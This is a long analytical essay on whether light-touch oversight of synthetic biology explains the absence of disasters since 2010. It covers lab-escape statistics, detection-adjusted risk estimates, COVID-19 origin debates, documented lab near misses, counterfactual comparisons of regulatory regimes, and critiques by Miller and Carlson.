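One audit gives a rough idea of how many incidents the official count can miss. Laboratories often kill a pathogen so that they can study it under lighter precautions, but sometimes the pathogen survives. The select agent programme had identified ten such incidents between 2003 and 2015. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found eleven more, so the programme had identified fewer than half of the known cases. Nobody knows how many both missed. In the best-known case, a US military laboratory sent live anthrax to almost 200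 other laboratories over twelve years, believing it was dead.

### Adjusting the rule of three

The rule of three assumes that every incident becomes known. If the true rate of incidents is *p* per lab-year, and the detection probability is *d*, then known incidents occur at a rate of *p* × *d*. The rule of three limits only this lower rate:

*p* × *d* ≤ 3 ÷ *n*

Dividing both sides by *d* gives the limit on the true rate:

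*p* ≤ 3 ÷ (*n* × *d*).

Incomplete detection has the same effect as observing fewer lab-years. If only one escape in five would be detected, 210 lab-years without a known escape provide only as much evidence as 42 lab-years of perfect observation.

| Detection probability | Upper limit on the escape rate after 210 lab-years |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 2.9% |
| 20% | 7.1% |
| 10% | 14% |

Nobody has measured the probability that an escape of engineered flu would be detected. A low probability would undermine one of the few firm conclusions that the flu record seemed to support, that Klotz's highest escape rates, 1.6% to 2.8% per lab-year, are too high. If every escape became known, those rates would leave at most a 3% chance of none in 210 lab-years. If the detection probability were 20%, to take an illustrative figure, the chance of no known escape would be 51% at the lower rate and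 31% at the higher one, so the record would be only weak evidence against either.

The probability of detection also depends on how severe the harm is. People are far more likely to notice a pandemic than one mild infection, though they may not be able to tell where the pandemic started. A single value of *d* for all incidents would therefore be too high for small escapes or too low for large ones.

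Records can also omit important details about the failures they do contain. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a safety monitor in a self-driving car that can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. They compared two assessors who use conservative Bayesian inference, one who knows which kind of failure occurred and one who knows only that something failed.

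Both assessors reach the same conclusion from the same data until the first failure, after which their conclusions can differ greatly. In one example, the monitor made about 900 billion correct decisions and then failed once. The assessor who knew the type of failure needed roughly ten trillion more correct decisions to regain the earlier level of confidence, about a thousand times as many as the assessor who did not distinguish between the two types. Under weaker starting beliefs, no number of correct decisions would be enough. Not knowing the type of failure had made the second assessor too optimistic, even with a method designed to be cautious.

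Salako and Muhammad do not model unobserved failures, so their result doesn't replace the adjustment for *d*. It is relevant to what happens after a laboratory infection. Eight of the eleven infections in Klotz's list are unexplained, so nobody can tell whether a new glove, a new air filter or better training would have prevented them.

### COVID-19 and a wager on a million casualties

Unlike the Tokyo release, COVID-19 got the whole world's attention, but almost seven years later there is no agreement on how it began.

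The World Health Organization's expert group on the origins of new pathogens (SAGO) reported in June 2025 that the weight of the available evidence suggests the virus that causes COVID-19 spread to people from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. SAGO could not investigate or exclude a laboratory accident because China had not provided information the group had requested, including details of the work and safety conditions at laboratories in Wuhan.

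US intelligence agencies disagree. The table combines the declassified summary that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published in June 2023, the confidence levels that the agencies or the press have made public, and the CIA's revised judgement of January 2025.

| Body | Origin it considers more likely | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council and four agencies | Natural contact with an infected animal | Low |
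| FBI | Laboratory | Moderate |
| Department of Energy | Laboratory | Low |
| CIA | Laboratory | Low |
| One other agency | Undecided | None stated |

Low confidence means that the information is fragmentary or hard to corroborate. Counting the US agencies' judgments as votes would therefore be a mistake, especially since the agencies share much of their evidence. German newspapers reported in March 2025 that Germany's foreign intelligence service had put the probability of a laboratory origin at 80% to 95% in 2020.

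A laboratory origin would not necessarily involve synthetic biology, because a researcher could have caught a natural virus from a sample or an animal. According to the 2023 summary, almost all the US agencies judged that nobody had genetically engineered the virus, and all judged that nobody had developed it as a weapon.

The distinction matters for a well-known bet. In 2002 the British astronomer Martin Rees predicted that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. By bioerror he meant an accident with effects like those of an attack. In 2017 the psychologist Steven Pinker bet $400 against him. COVID-19 was large enough and early enough to meet the terms, so the outcome depends on its cause:

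| Origin of COVID-19 | The wager | The record of synthetic biology |
|---|---|---|
| Infected animals, with no research involved | Pinker wins | No major incident |
| Research accident with a natural virus | Rees wins | No major incident with an engineered organism |
| Research accident with an engineered virus | Rees wins | One major incident, with millions of deaths |

In the second case, synthetic biology would not have caused the disaster, but only because the escaped virus was natural. The accident would still reveal a serious failure of laboratory safety, and an engineered virus can escape by the same routes.

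The third case would raise the upper limit on how often such disasters happen by surprisingly little, from one every five years with no events in fifteen years to about one every three with a single event. It would change low estimates much more. Someone who believed that engineered pandemics happen once in a thousand years would have put the chance of seeing one in those fifteen years at only 1.5%.

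Many people judge the origin of COVID-19 partly by how rare they think laboratory accidents are. That is reasonable, but it would be circular for them to then count a natural origin as new evidence that such accidents are rare. The same objection applies to people who start from the belief that laboratories leak constantly and then count a laboratory origin as evidence for it.

Because the virus's origin is unresolved, premise 1, that no major incident has happened, rests on a judgement about disputed evidence. The uncertainty alone does not make a laboratory accident likely, but anyone who relies on the premise should say how sure they are that nobody engineered the virus.

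### Bites, spills and a loose hose

Accidents that nearly caused serious harm are better documented. *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* (Ross and Harper, 2023), a survey published by the British policy institute Chatham House, found that accidents with dangerous pathogens still happen regularly and that avoidable human error causes most of them.

Between 1 January 2015 and 1 June 2020, the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill reported 28 incidents with genetically engineered organisms to NIH. ProPublica's *Here Are Six Accidents UNC Researchers Had With Lab-Created Coronaviruses* describes the six that involved coronaviruses, all in level-3 laboratories:

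| Date | Virus type | Accident | Response | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | SARS-related | An infected mouse escaped briefly onto the floor | Two workers monitored for 10 days | Neither fell ill |
| October 2015 | SARS-related | A container fell and spilled | Three workers monitored for 10 days | None fell ill |
| November 2015 | MERS | A cage with contaminated bedding fell | Two workers monitored for 10 days | Neither fell ill |
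| February 2016 | SARS-related | A mouse bit a researcher through two layers of gloves | Mask in public, temperature checks | She did not fall ill |
| April 2017 | SARS-related | A plate of virus fell and spilled | Ordinary self-monitoring | Not stated |
| April 2020 | SARS-CoV-2 adapted to mice | A mouse bit a researcher's finger, apparently without breaking the skin | 14 days of quarantine at home | Not stated |

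After the bite in 2016, university officials discussed isolating the researcher but let her go out in public wearing a surgical mask. ProPublica points out that people can spread some coronaviruses before they have symptoms, so temperature checks might have detected an infection too late.

The university removed the names of the viruses from the reports it released, although NIH's guidelines entitle the public to them. NIH confirmed the types of virus involved in the SARS-related incidents. The university said it had told the proper agencies and taken corrective action. Outside experts told ProPublica that without the details it was hard to judge how dangerous the accidents were.

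North Carolina's count of 28 doesn't show that it was unusually careless. It may have had more reports because it did more of this work, or because its staff reported accidents that others would not have. Before the journalist's enquiry, the University of Minnesota would have looked better in such a comparison because accidents there had gone unreported.

On the Friday before Labor Day in 2011, a ferret at the Mount Sinai School of Medicine in Manhattan bit a researcher through two pairs of gloves. Three days earlier, researchers had given the ferret a recombinant strain of the 1918 flu, which killed between 20 and 50 million people. According to The Intercept's *Accident With 1918 Pandemic Virus Raises Questions About Pathogen Research*, the bitten researcher received a flu shot and an antiviral drug, spent a week in unsupervised quarantine at home, where he lived alone, and did not fall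 ill.

Mount Sinai reported the bite to NIH, the CDC and the Department of Agriculture. NIH's guidelines allowed home quarantine, because people usually catch flu by breathing it in. The biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz nevertheless called the bite a significant breach. The virologist Jesse Bloom thought the response was appropriate, but argued that if such accidents happen even without negligence, nobody should do experiments with the 1918 virus at all.

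The most contested incidents happened in Yoshihiro Kawaoka's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, one of the two labs that had made H5N1 spread between ferrets. According to The Intercept's *Lab That Created Risky Avian Flu Had "Unacceptable" Biosafety Protocols*, a researcher there pricked his finger with a needle in November 2013 while handling a hybrid of H5N1 and a human flu virus. The university moved his family to a hotel, then sent him home to quarantine for a week. A week before the needle accident, a colleague had spilled another modified H5N1 strain and splashed his protective suit, which left his ankles bare.

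NIH accepted home quarantine for low-risk accidents like this one. But it discovered that the university planned to quarantine researchers at home even after high-risk exposures, although Kawaoka had told NIH he had access to a dedicated quarantine apartment. NIH threatened to suspend or end his grant, and the university changed its plan.

The second Wisconsin incident took place on 9 December 2019, when the air hose of a trainee's respirator came loose for a few seconds. The trainee had been watching two colleagues take samples from ferrets in an H5N1 transmission experiment. UW–Madison's *Dec. 9, 2019* states that the ferrets were in filtered cages at the time and that staff had already disinfected the work area. The university told the select agent programme at once, but it did not send NIH's Office of Science Policy a formal report until 10 February 2020 because it had decided that nobody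 had been exposed under NIH's criteria.

In 2023 the journalist Alison Young criticised the university's handling of both incidents in *USA Today*. Ackerman, the university's vice chancellor for research, replied in *UW–Madison responds to USA Today opinion piece about lab safety* (2023). He dated the needle accident to December 2013, stressed that it was low-risk, and described the exchange with NIH as "straightforward" clarification. He also wrote that Kawaoka had told his NIH funder about the hose incident within days and that NIH later found the university's actions appropriate.

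Ackerman is more convincing about the hose, since there was little virus in the room to breathe in and the university told one regulator immediately. His description of 2013 is harder to accept. NIH raised "significant concerns" about biosafety in its letters, and The Intercept found no other case in 18 years of files in which NIH had threatened to withhold funding. The university was right that the needle accident carried a low risk, but the plan for a worse accident was defective, and nobody corrected it until the needle accident happened.

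### Danger and protection in the same event

In each of these near misses, at least one thing went wrong and something prevented serious harm. Whether a near miss should worry or reassure us depends on what prevented the harm.

Both workers were wearing respirators, which are meant for such accidents, when the cage fell in North Carolina. The accident is decent evidence that the protection works. When the mouse bit the researcher in 2016, her gloves failed and nobody isolated her. She washed the wound thoroughly. That may have helped, or the bite may not have carried enough virus to infect her.

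Luck was plainly the reason some accidents did no harm. At the University of California, Irvine, in 2010, a machine for sterilising waste leaked steam and water, potentially exposing eight people to the SARS virus. The machine had already become hot enough that the virus was probably dead. If it had leaked earlier in the cycle, the steam and water might have been infectious.

A few near misses that ended well can't, on their own, show that the last line of defence is strong. Probably none of the six coronavirus accidents in North Carolina caused an infection. But even if each accident had carried a 39% chance of infection, there would still have been a 5% chance that none of them would cause one.

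### From near misses to a rate

Precursor analysis uses near misses to estimate the risk of a disaster that has not happened. Nuclear regulators apply it to faults at reactors. The analyst splits the path to disaster into stages, estimates each from whatever data exist, and multiplies:

*pandemics per lab-year = exposures per lab-year × chance of infection per exposure × chance that an infection spreads worldwide*

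The early stages of an accident happen often enough to count. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, the CDC received 639 reports of possible releases from 2004 to 2010, and 11 of them (about 1.7%) involved an infection.

For the last stage, Klotz (2019) suggests in *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* that one release of a contagious flu virus would have about a 15% chance of starting a pandemic. He averaged the results of two methods. A mathematical model of branching chains of infection gave about 20%, and a simulation of people moving through a community gave 5% to 15%.

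Suppose a flu laboratory has one possible exposure a year. Multiplying that by 1.7% and then by 15% gives about a 0.26% chance of a pandemic per lab-year, or one pandemic every 390 years. This is higher than Lipsitch and Inglesby's range of 0.01% to 0.1% per lab-year, yet fourteen such laboratories would have had a 58% chance of getting through fifteen years without a pandemic, so a worrying number of near misses is compatible with a record without a pandemic.

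By this calculation, the most helpful safeguard would be for laboratories to isolate everyone after a known exposure. If this stopped nine out of ten infections from spreading, the risk would fall to about one pandemic every 3,900 years. Letting the bitten researcher in North Carolina go out in public made no difference to her in the end, but it affected one of the most important terms in the formula, the chance that an infection spreads.

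But the inputs are unreliable. The 1.7% figure comes from data on many pathogens, most of them unlike flu. Exposures can range from a trivial spill to a deep bite, so their number depends on what a laboratory counts. Gryphon Scientific thought the data on human error in laboratories were so limited that it used error rates from transport, chemical plants and nuclear power.

Klotz disagreed, arguing that people make much the same mistakes whatever virus they handle, so records from other laboratories are a fair guide. Human error accounted for 79% of incidents reported to the select agent programme from 2009 to 2015 and 67% of those reported to NIH. He used such records to estimate a 20% chance of at least one escape from ten flu laboratories in ten years. Multiplied by his 15%, that gives about a 3% chance of a pandemic per decade.

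Fouchier replied to this sort of reasoning that his laboratory took better precautions than most. Klotz accepts that one of these precautions, having staff handle animals in pairs, is a good idea that seldom appears in the NIH reports. He doubts that training makes much difference, because the laboratories that had unnoticed infections described similar training.

The calculation's most serious weakness is that it starts from exposures that somebody noticed. For eight of the eleven infections in Klotz's list, nobody could identify an accident. If most infections come from unnoticed events, an estimate based on known bites and spills will miss the main route. Isolation after an accident wouldn't have helped those eight workers either, because they had no reason to isolate.

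### Why near misses can make people bolder

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University found that a near miss often makes people less careful, even though it should make them more so, at least when luck prevented the harm.

*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008) describes how students, NASA staff and space contractors judged a fictional manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft. Under time pressure, the manager had skipped a review and left a possible design flaw uninvestigated. One group read that the mission went smoothly. Another read that the flaw caused a problem, but the craft survived because it happened to be facing the right way relative to the sun. A third read that the craft was unlucky and the mission failed. Participants judged the manager about the same after the lucky escape as after the smooth mission, and more harshly after the failure.

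This resembles the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found in judgements of doctors. Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses also affect what people do next. Participants controlled a simulated rover on Mars and chose whether to drive on through a probable dust storm or stop until it passed. Everyone received the same figures for the risk of damage. Some also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed, and these participants were more willing to drive on. Dillon and Tinsley explain that the storm felt less dangerous to them, although the stated odds had not changed.

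Outside an experiment, nobody is told the true odds. A laboratory that has had ten needle accidents and no infections has learned that infection after a needle accident is probably not very common there. It has also learned that needle accidents happen often, and it would be a mistake to forget this because nobody was infected.

How a near miss is described can affect the lesson people take from it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), a later set of experiments about hurricanes, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people took fewer precautions after hearing that earlier storms had left them unharmed, and more after hearing how close the damage had come. These were mostly hypothetical choices by people with nothing at stake, so the size of the effect among virologists is unknown.

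Washington University and NIH interpreted the same events differently. Within 14 months of the chikungunya infection, two more researchers at the university pricked themselves while working with infected mice. Both reported it immediately and neither caught the virus. The university's biosafety officer told The Intercept that this was a success, and in one respect it was, because accidents had become more likely to be detected. NIH noticed that the first of the two accidents had happened in the same laboratory as the infection, and "strongly" recommended more training.

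## What would have happened under other rules

NIH responded to the needle accidents at Washington University by recommending more training. If the university had then gone a year without an accident, the training might have been the reason, or there might have been no accidents anyway. To find out, we would have to observe the same laboratories over the same year without the training, which is impossible.

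Philosophers call a claim about what would have happened in other circumstances a counterfactual. Anyone who says that a policy worked is making one, because the effect of a policy is a difference:

*effect of a policy = harm under an alternative − harm under the policy*

Whether light-touch oversight made synthetic biology safer depends on which rules we compare it with, so we have to name the alternative. Similarly, a cyclist in a thin jacket on a freezing day is warmer than he would be in a T-shirt but colder than he would be in a winter coat.

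### No oversight, a moratorium or a licence

After 2010, governments could have chosen no oversight of synthetic biology, a moratorium, or mandatory licensing, under which every laboratory, public or private, would need permission for its work. To compare these alternatives, we can use the 210 lab-years of work on the most worrying flu viruses and Klotz's 2015 estimate of a 0.2% chance of an escape per lab-year. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the escape rate would have been ten times as high without oversight and half as high with licensing, and that a moratorium would have stopped the work.

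| Rules | Escape rate per lab-year | Expected escapes in 210 lab-years | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 2% | 4.2 | 1.4% |
| The actual rules | 0.2% | 0.42 | 66% |
| Mandatory licensing | 0.1% | 0.21 | 81% |
| Moratorium on the research | 0 | 0 | 100% |

On these figures, the actual rules prevented almost four escapes compared with no oversight, but allowed 0.2 more than licensing would have and 0.4 more than a moratorium would have. The flu laboratories' record is evidence only about the actual rules, because the other scenarios never happened.

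The commissioners had already rejected unrestricted freedom for researchers, so they were choosing between the existing rules and stricter ones. Advice to keep the existing rules can prevent harm only if the stricter rules would have caused harm.

The polio vaccine nOPV2 has started outbreaks, but its developers engineered it because the older vaccine virus reverts to a dangerous form more often. If a moratorium on releasing synthetic organisms had covered vaccines, countries would have had to keep using the older one, probably with more outbreaks. The American Society for Microbiology raised a similar concern in July 2026, when the US government banned federal funding for the most dangerous virus experiments. It said the ban was so broad that it would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight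 of foreign collaboration*.

The moratorium that campaigners actually proposed in 2010 would have done nothing about the flu laboratories, because it exempted laboratory research.

### Sixteen years of changing rules

US oversight has changed so often since 2010 that no single set of rules can account for the whole record. In the table, "gain-of-function" research means experiments that give an organism a new or stronger property, such as the ability to spread through the air.

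| Date | Change | Who had to comply |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Guidance asks DNA companies to screen orders | Nobody |
| 2012 and 2014 | Reviews begin for seven kinds of experiment with listed pathogens and toxins | Federal agencies, then the institutions they fund |
| 2013 | NIH extends its Guidelines from recombinant to synthetic DNA | Institutions with NIH money |
| 2014–2017 | Government pauses new funding for certain experiments on flu and two coronaviruses | Federally funded researchers |
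| 2017 | Health department adds a review of work that could make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous | Researchers seeking its money |
| 2024 | A new policy covers both kinds of reviewed research | Federally funded researchers |
| May 2025 | Executive order suspends federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research | Federally funded researchers |
| July 2026 | Government bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research | Federally funded researchers |
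| November 2026 | Researchers must buy synthetic DNA from approved sellers | Federally funded researchers |

The pause lasted about three years, and by October 2026 the suspension had lasted almost a year and a half. The government was therefore withholding money from at least some of the most feared experiments for more than a quarter of the time since the commission reported. Defenders of light-touch oversight can't claim those years as a success for it. Supporters of strict rules can't claim the whole record either, since NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the July 2026 policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

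Nearly all the new rules were conditions on federal money. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that Congress would have to act to stop all such research. Until then, institutions without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight. A privately funded laboratory could therefore have worked under much lighter rules than a university throughout the period, unless it held a listed pathogen. Nobody seems to have counted the lab-years of private work, so we don't know how much of the disaster-free record comes from the labs with the lightest rules.

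Oversight of DNA order screening was light-touch for almost the entire period. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says the Biden administration left dangerous gaps by letting companies vouch for their own compliance. The binding rule of 5 November 2026 came too late to explain the absence of disasters. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, published in the Chinese newspaper *China Science Daily*, that the government will phase in the rule over 340 days. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees*, from the security think tank NTI, notes that only Congress can extend it beyond federal grantees.

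Comparing strict years with lax ones would reveal little about the effect of the rules, even if the rules had changed more cleanly. The National Academies describe most US biosafety and biosecurity policy as "largely reactive", meaning that officials wrote it after crimes, accidents and outbreaks. Strict rules therefore tend to follow trouble, and a careless comparison could make them appear to cause it.

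The NIH Guidelines, the oldest of the rules, may also change soon. In August, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that covers all biohazards, including natural pathogens, and places lighter requirements on low-risk research.

### Advice that the government barely followed

In its report, the commission decided against regulation and set out a programme of other measures instead. In February 2012 the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a research institute in Washington, published a scorecard on the programme. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Synthetic Biology Policy Gets Dismal Score Card* reports that the government had fulfilled none of the 18 recommendations and that seven had prompted no federal activity. A news report that the Center for Genetics and Society also carried adds that the scorecard found "no activities identified"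 in the president's office on the first recommendation.

The Center for Genetics and Society was a critic of the commission, and the scorecard came only 14 months after the report, before the 18-month deadlines had passed. Some of the later changes in the table match the spirit of the commissioners' recommendations. But in the first year or so there was little sign of the prudent vigilance they had recommended.

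The government did follow the commission's advice against new regulation, which required no effort. The NIH Guidelines, the select agent rules and voluntary DNA screening would have existed even if President Obama had never asked for a review. The commission's report may therefore have had almost no effect, even if that oversight prevented a great deal of harm.

### Two quiet continents

The European Union seems to offer a comparison. It has no law specifically on synthetic biology, but two directives on genetic modification cover most of the field. One governs contained use, meaning work in laboratories and factories, and the other deliberate release into the environment.

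US policy is based on the risks of a product, but the European directives apply whenever someone genetically modifies an organism, regardless of who funds the work. A laboratory must assess the risks and notify a national authority before it starts, and for more dangerous work it must wait for consent. Nobody may release a modified organism without authorisation.

Neither Europe nor the United States has had a publicly established major incident with an engineered organism since 2010. Suppose the European rules halve the escape rate from 0.2% to 0.1% per lab-year, and each side has had 100 lab-years of risky work. The chance of no escapes on either side would then be only about 1.1 times what it would be if the European rules made no difference. A standard statistical test would need about 23,500 lab-years from each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the halving. By then, the United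 States would have had about 47 escapes and Europe about 24.

The comparison is also flawed because Europe is stricter only in some respects. Its directives deal mainly with accidents and releases and do little about deliberate misuse, whereas the US select agent rules require the FBI to vet laboratory staff. Strict rules may also target the wrong organisms. In 2013 a British government advisory committee concluded that the European approach regulates some organisms and ignores others regardless of their capacity to harm the environment.

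The ferret experiments show how little the difference between European and American rules can matter. Fouchier's team worked in Rotterdam, under the European directives, and Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, under the American rules. Neither system stopped the work, which many people regard as the most dangerous in the field, and NIH helped pay for both projects.

### What a fair comparison would need

To measure the effect of oversight, researchers would need places or periods with different rules but similar amounts of risky work. They would also have to count something more common than disasters, such as needle accidents or infections.

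In an invented example, country A introduces licensing and its needle accidents fall from ten to six per hundred lab-years. Over the same period, accidents in country B, which changed nothing, fall from ten to eight, perhaps because manufacturers began to sell safer needles. If A would have improved as much as B without licensing, then licensing prevented only two of the four accidents by which A's rate fell.

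Even that comparison fails if licensing also changes what people report. If inspectors in country A find accidents that supervisors used to hide, the policy could look like a failure even if it reduced accidents.

Spillover across borders is harder to fix. DNA companies sell internationally, so a rule in one large market can change behaviour in others. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that conditions on access to the US market may lead companies elsewhere to adopt screening without a treaty. The July 2026 policy also requires foreign laboratories to meet US safety standards if they want US funding. When safety practices spread like this, countries with weak rules do nearly as well as countries with strong ones, which makes the strong rules look useless.

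A moratorium in one country can also drive dangerous experiments into another. Accidents then fall in the first country and rise in the second, which makes the moratorium look more effective than it was. Pandemics cannot be compared this way at all, because they reach both countries wherever they begin. Europe and America therefore do not have separate records of avoiding them. Tests of individual safeguards avoid some of these difficulties because they do not depend on comparing countries.

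### Other reasons for the silence

There are at least five explanations other than oversight for the absence of disasters. Even without a comparison group, investigators could look for evidence that only oversight would produce.

| Rival explanation | What would support it | What would favour oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Few people want to attack | Police files contain hardly any biological plots | Police files contain plots that ended when a seller refused an order |
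| Laboratory work is hard | Plotters got the materials they needed and still failed | Skilled plotters failed because they could not get materials |
| Treaty norms restrain states | Officials in capable states rejected weapons because of the treaty | Very little, since laboratory rules seldom bind a secret state programme |
| Police stop plots | Informers and surveillance exposed the plotters | Screening or a laboratory's own checks exposed them |
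| Laboratories take ordinary care | Laboratories outside the rules have as few accidents as those under them | Laboratories outside the rules have more accidents |

Aum Shinrikyo obtained anthrax bacteria, equipment and a rooftop in Tokyo but made nobody ill, which suggests that the difficulty of the work helps explain the absence of synthetic biology disasters. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme after ratifying the treaty banning such weapons, so treaty norms can't fully explain why states haven't caused such a disaster.

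In 2006 a journalist from *The Guardian* ordered a fragment of smallpox DNA online, and the company delivered it to his home. If nobody exploited such gaps before the 2010 screening guidance, screening cannot be the only reason that nobody has used synthetic DNA for a major attack since. There were no major attacks before the guidance, so the number could not have fallen after it.

The difficulty may not last, though. In the 2025 trial, novices with language models did no better than novices without them, and people suspected that a lack of tacit knowledge was the obstacle. According to Homeland Security News Wire's digest of biosecurity news, *Our Picks*, SecureBio and RAND have since analysed the transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Better models could fix the bad advice much faster than people could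 learn the lab skills.

Two explanations can also be true at once, which makes the counterfactual test hard to interpret. If a door has two locks and a burglar can pick neither, removing just one would not let him in. Each lock therefore seems to have no effect when tested alone, even though he could get in if both were removed. Screening and the difficulty of laboratory work may be like these locks. Screening may have prevented almost nothing since 2010 and could still become essential once the work gets easier.

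### Miller and the missing crops

Henry Miller, a former official of the US Food and Drug Administration, thinks genetic engineering has had far too much oversight. His *Tales of Woe* (Miller, 2019) cites an industry survey that put the average cost of bringing a new engineered crop trait to market at $136 million, including $35.1 million for regulatory testing and registration. Large companies can afford that for maize or soya, but small firms and universities can't afford it for a vegetable. Miller says this is the main reason that commodity crops make up more than 99% of the engineered crops farmers grow.

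Miller's most vivid example is a bacterium that lives on plants and helps frost form. In the early 1980s scientists removed the gene responsible, hoping that the altered "ice-minus" bacteria would displace the natural ones and protect crops. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided that the natural bacterium was a pest and that its harmless replacement was therefore a pesticide. Miller argues that the same reasoning would let the agency regulate dustbin lids because they keep out raccoons.

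He contrasts these costs with the safety record of engineered crops. In an earlier essay in Issues in Science and Technology, *Give Genetic Engineering Some Breathing Room*, he wrote that farmers had planted more than three billion acres of these crops and North Americans had eaten more than three trillion servings of food containing them, without one documented disruption of an ecosystem or "a single confirmed tummy ache".

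Those acres were planted under the rules that Miller wants to relax, so they are not evidence of what would have happened without those rules. Miller also complains that the EPA had approved only one engineered microorganism since 1997 under its rules for new chemicals, which weakens his evidence. If regulators kept nearly all the others out of the environment, the lack of damage from them is partly due to regulation, or at least to very little exposure.

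Miller has a better argument than the absence of disasters. Breeders have long used radiation and chemicals to alter plants, without comparable restrictions, even though these methods change genes less predictably than genetic engineering does. Their crops therefore serve as a rough comparison group. He also cites hundreds of risk-assessment experiments and a 2016 National Academies study that found no higher risk to human health from engineered foods than from conventional ones. For crops, this is a good case that regulation prevented little harm.

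The losses blamed on regulation also have to be compared with what would have happened without it. Frost cost California's farmers more than a billion dollars in January 2007, but nobody knows how much of that loss ice-minus bacteria would have prevented. The essay mentions 724 engineered lines of fruit, vegetables and other speciality plants that never reached the market. Some would probably have failed anyway, because most products do and because, as Miller complains, activists were campaigning against them. He is still right that these losses are easy to overlook, because regulators face an inquiry when they approve a harmful product but seldom hear from the people who would have benefited from a useful one they delayed.

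None of this supports light rules for dangerous viruses. Miller wants governments to regulate organisms according to their own properties, and by that standard the rules for an airborne H5N1 virus should be very strict.

### Carlson and the unscreened market

Rob Carlson, who charted the falling price of synthetic DNA, goes further than Miller and thinks restricting access to DNA makes everyone less safe. In *Written comments for Artificial Intelligence and Automated Laboratories for Biotechnology*, prepared for a National Academies workshop in April 2024, he argues that restricting a technology with a large market and many producers encourages piracy. He says the 2010 screening guidance has already created perverse incentives, and that no data suggest regulating such technologies improves security.

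Carlson imagines a world without screening, in which suspicious customers buy DNA from ordinary companies that keep records police can use. In this account, screening drives the same customers to sellers who ask no questions, or to making DNA on their own machines. Screening then does more harm than good if losing track of these customers matters more than the orders it blocks.

Experts who support the November 2026 rule concede that people could evade it. According to 王, Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that an attacker could order short fragments from several companies and join them together, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rule does not cover the DNA-making machines already in use. But an attacker who has to buy a machine, or assemble a gene from dozens of fragments, faces extra steps at which he can fail. Supporting Carlson's stronger claim would require evidence that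 screening has moved customers into an unscreened market, and that police have lost sight of people they would otherwise have caught.

The sellers do not seem to share his fear. Hopkins reports that the industry supports making screening a legal requirement, but she warns of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Established firms may like a rule that is expensive for their smaller competitors.

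Carlson also says that regulators must explain how their rules will improve security before imposing them, whereas the 58 organisations of 2010 put the burden of proof on the developers of synthetic organisms. When there is hardly any evidence, whoever carries the burden of proof loses, so each side is asking to win by default. Almost sixteen years without a disaster do not prove either that voluntary screening worked or that it created insecurity.

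### How lucky is lucky

Critics at the other extreme think governance is too weak to deserve credit for the absence of disasters. *Can We Globally Govern Synthetic Biology Before Disaster?*, the 2025 introduction to a series of blog posts, counts about twenty international institutions with some responsibility for the field, but says that most of the governance is voluntary and that the treaty against biological weapons has no verification system. Its author believes governments are waiting for proof that only a disaster will provide. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* calls the record of intercepting biological materials at US borders "defined more by luck than by design". It adds that unlicensed laboratories have operated inside the country until someone found them by accident.

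To say that we avoided disaster by luck is to say that if we could rerun the years since 2010 many times under the same rules, a large share of the reruns would end in disaster. At the highest rate that Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated, the flu laboratories would have caused a pandemic in about 19% of the reruns, so on that estimate we were somewhat lucky.

The record counts more heavily against a critic who thinks that 80% of the reruns would have ended in disaster. She gave the absence of disasters a 20% chance, while someone who considered the field very safe might have given it 98%, so the record favours his view by about five to one. She can still be right, but she needs other evidence, such as the accidents in which only chance prevented an infection. The blog series avoids this problem because it calls governance already inadequate on the grounds of how much harm an engineered disease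 could do, not because a disaster was likely by now.

### Proportionate to what danger

Preventive success requires that a disaster was likely under weaker rules (premise 3) and that the actual rules averted it (premise 4). There is little evidence for either. Proportionate success is easier to support because it is compatible with every rival explanation for the absence of disasters. If few people wanted to attack and hardly any of them could, light rules were appropriate to the threat from attackers, whether or not the rules stopped anyone.

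That defence assumes the danger was so small that stricter rules would have done more harm than they prevented. The assumption is reasonable for amateurs, and for companies that use yeast or *E. coli* to make drugs. For the flu laboratories, it depends on whose estimate of the accident rate is right. Suppose a stricter rule would have halved the risk of a pandemic, and a pandemic would kill 20 million people, the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's corrected range.

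| Source of the estimate | Expected deaths per lab-year | Deaths prevented per lab-year by halving the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, lowest rate | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Gryphon Scientific's figures | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Fouchier, own laboratory | 0.0006 | 0.0003 |

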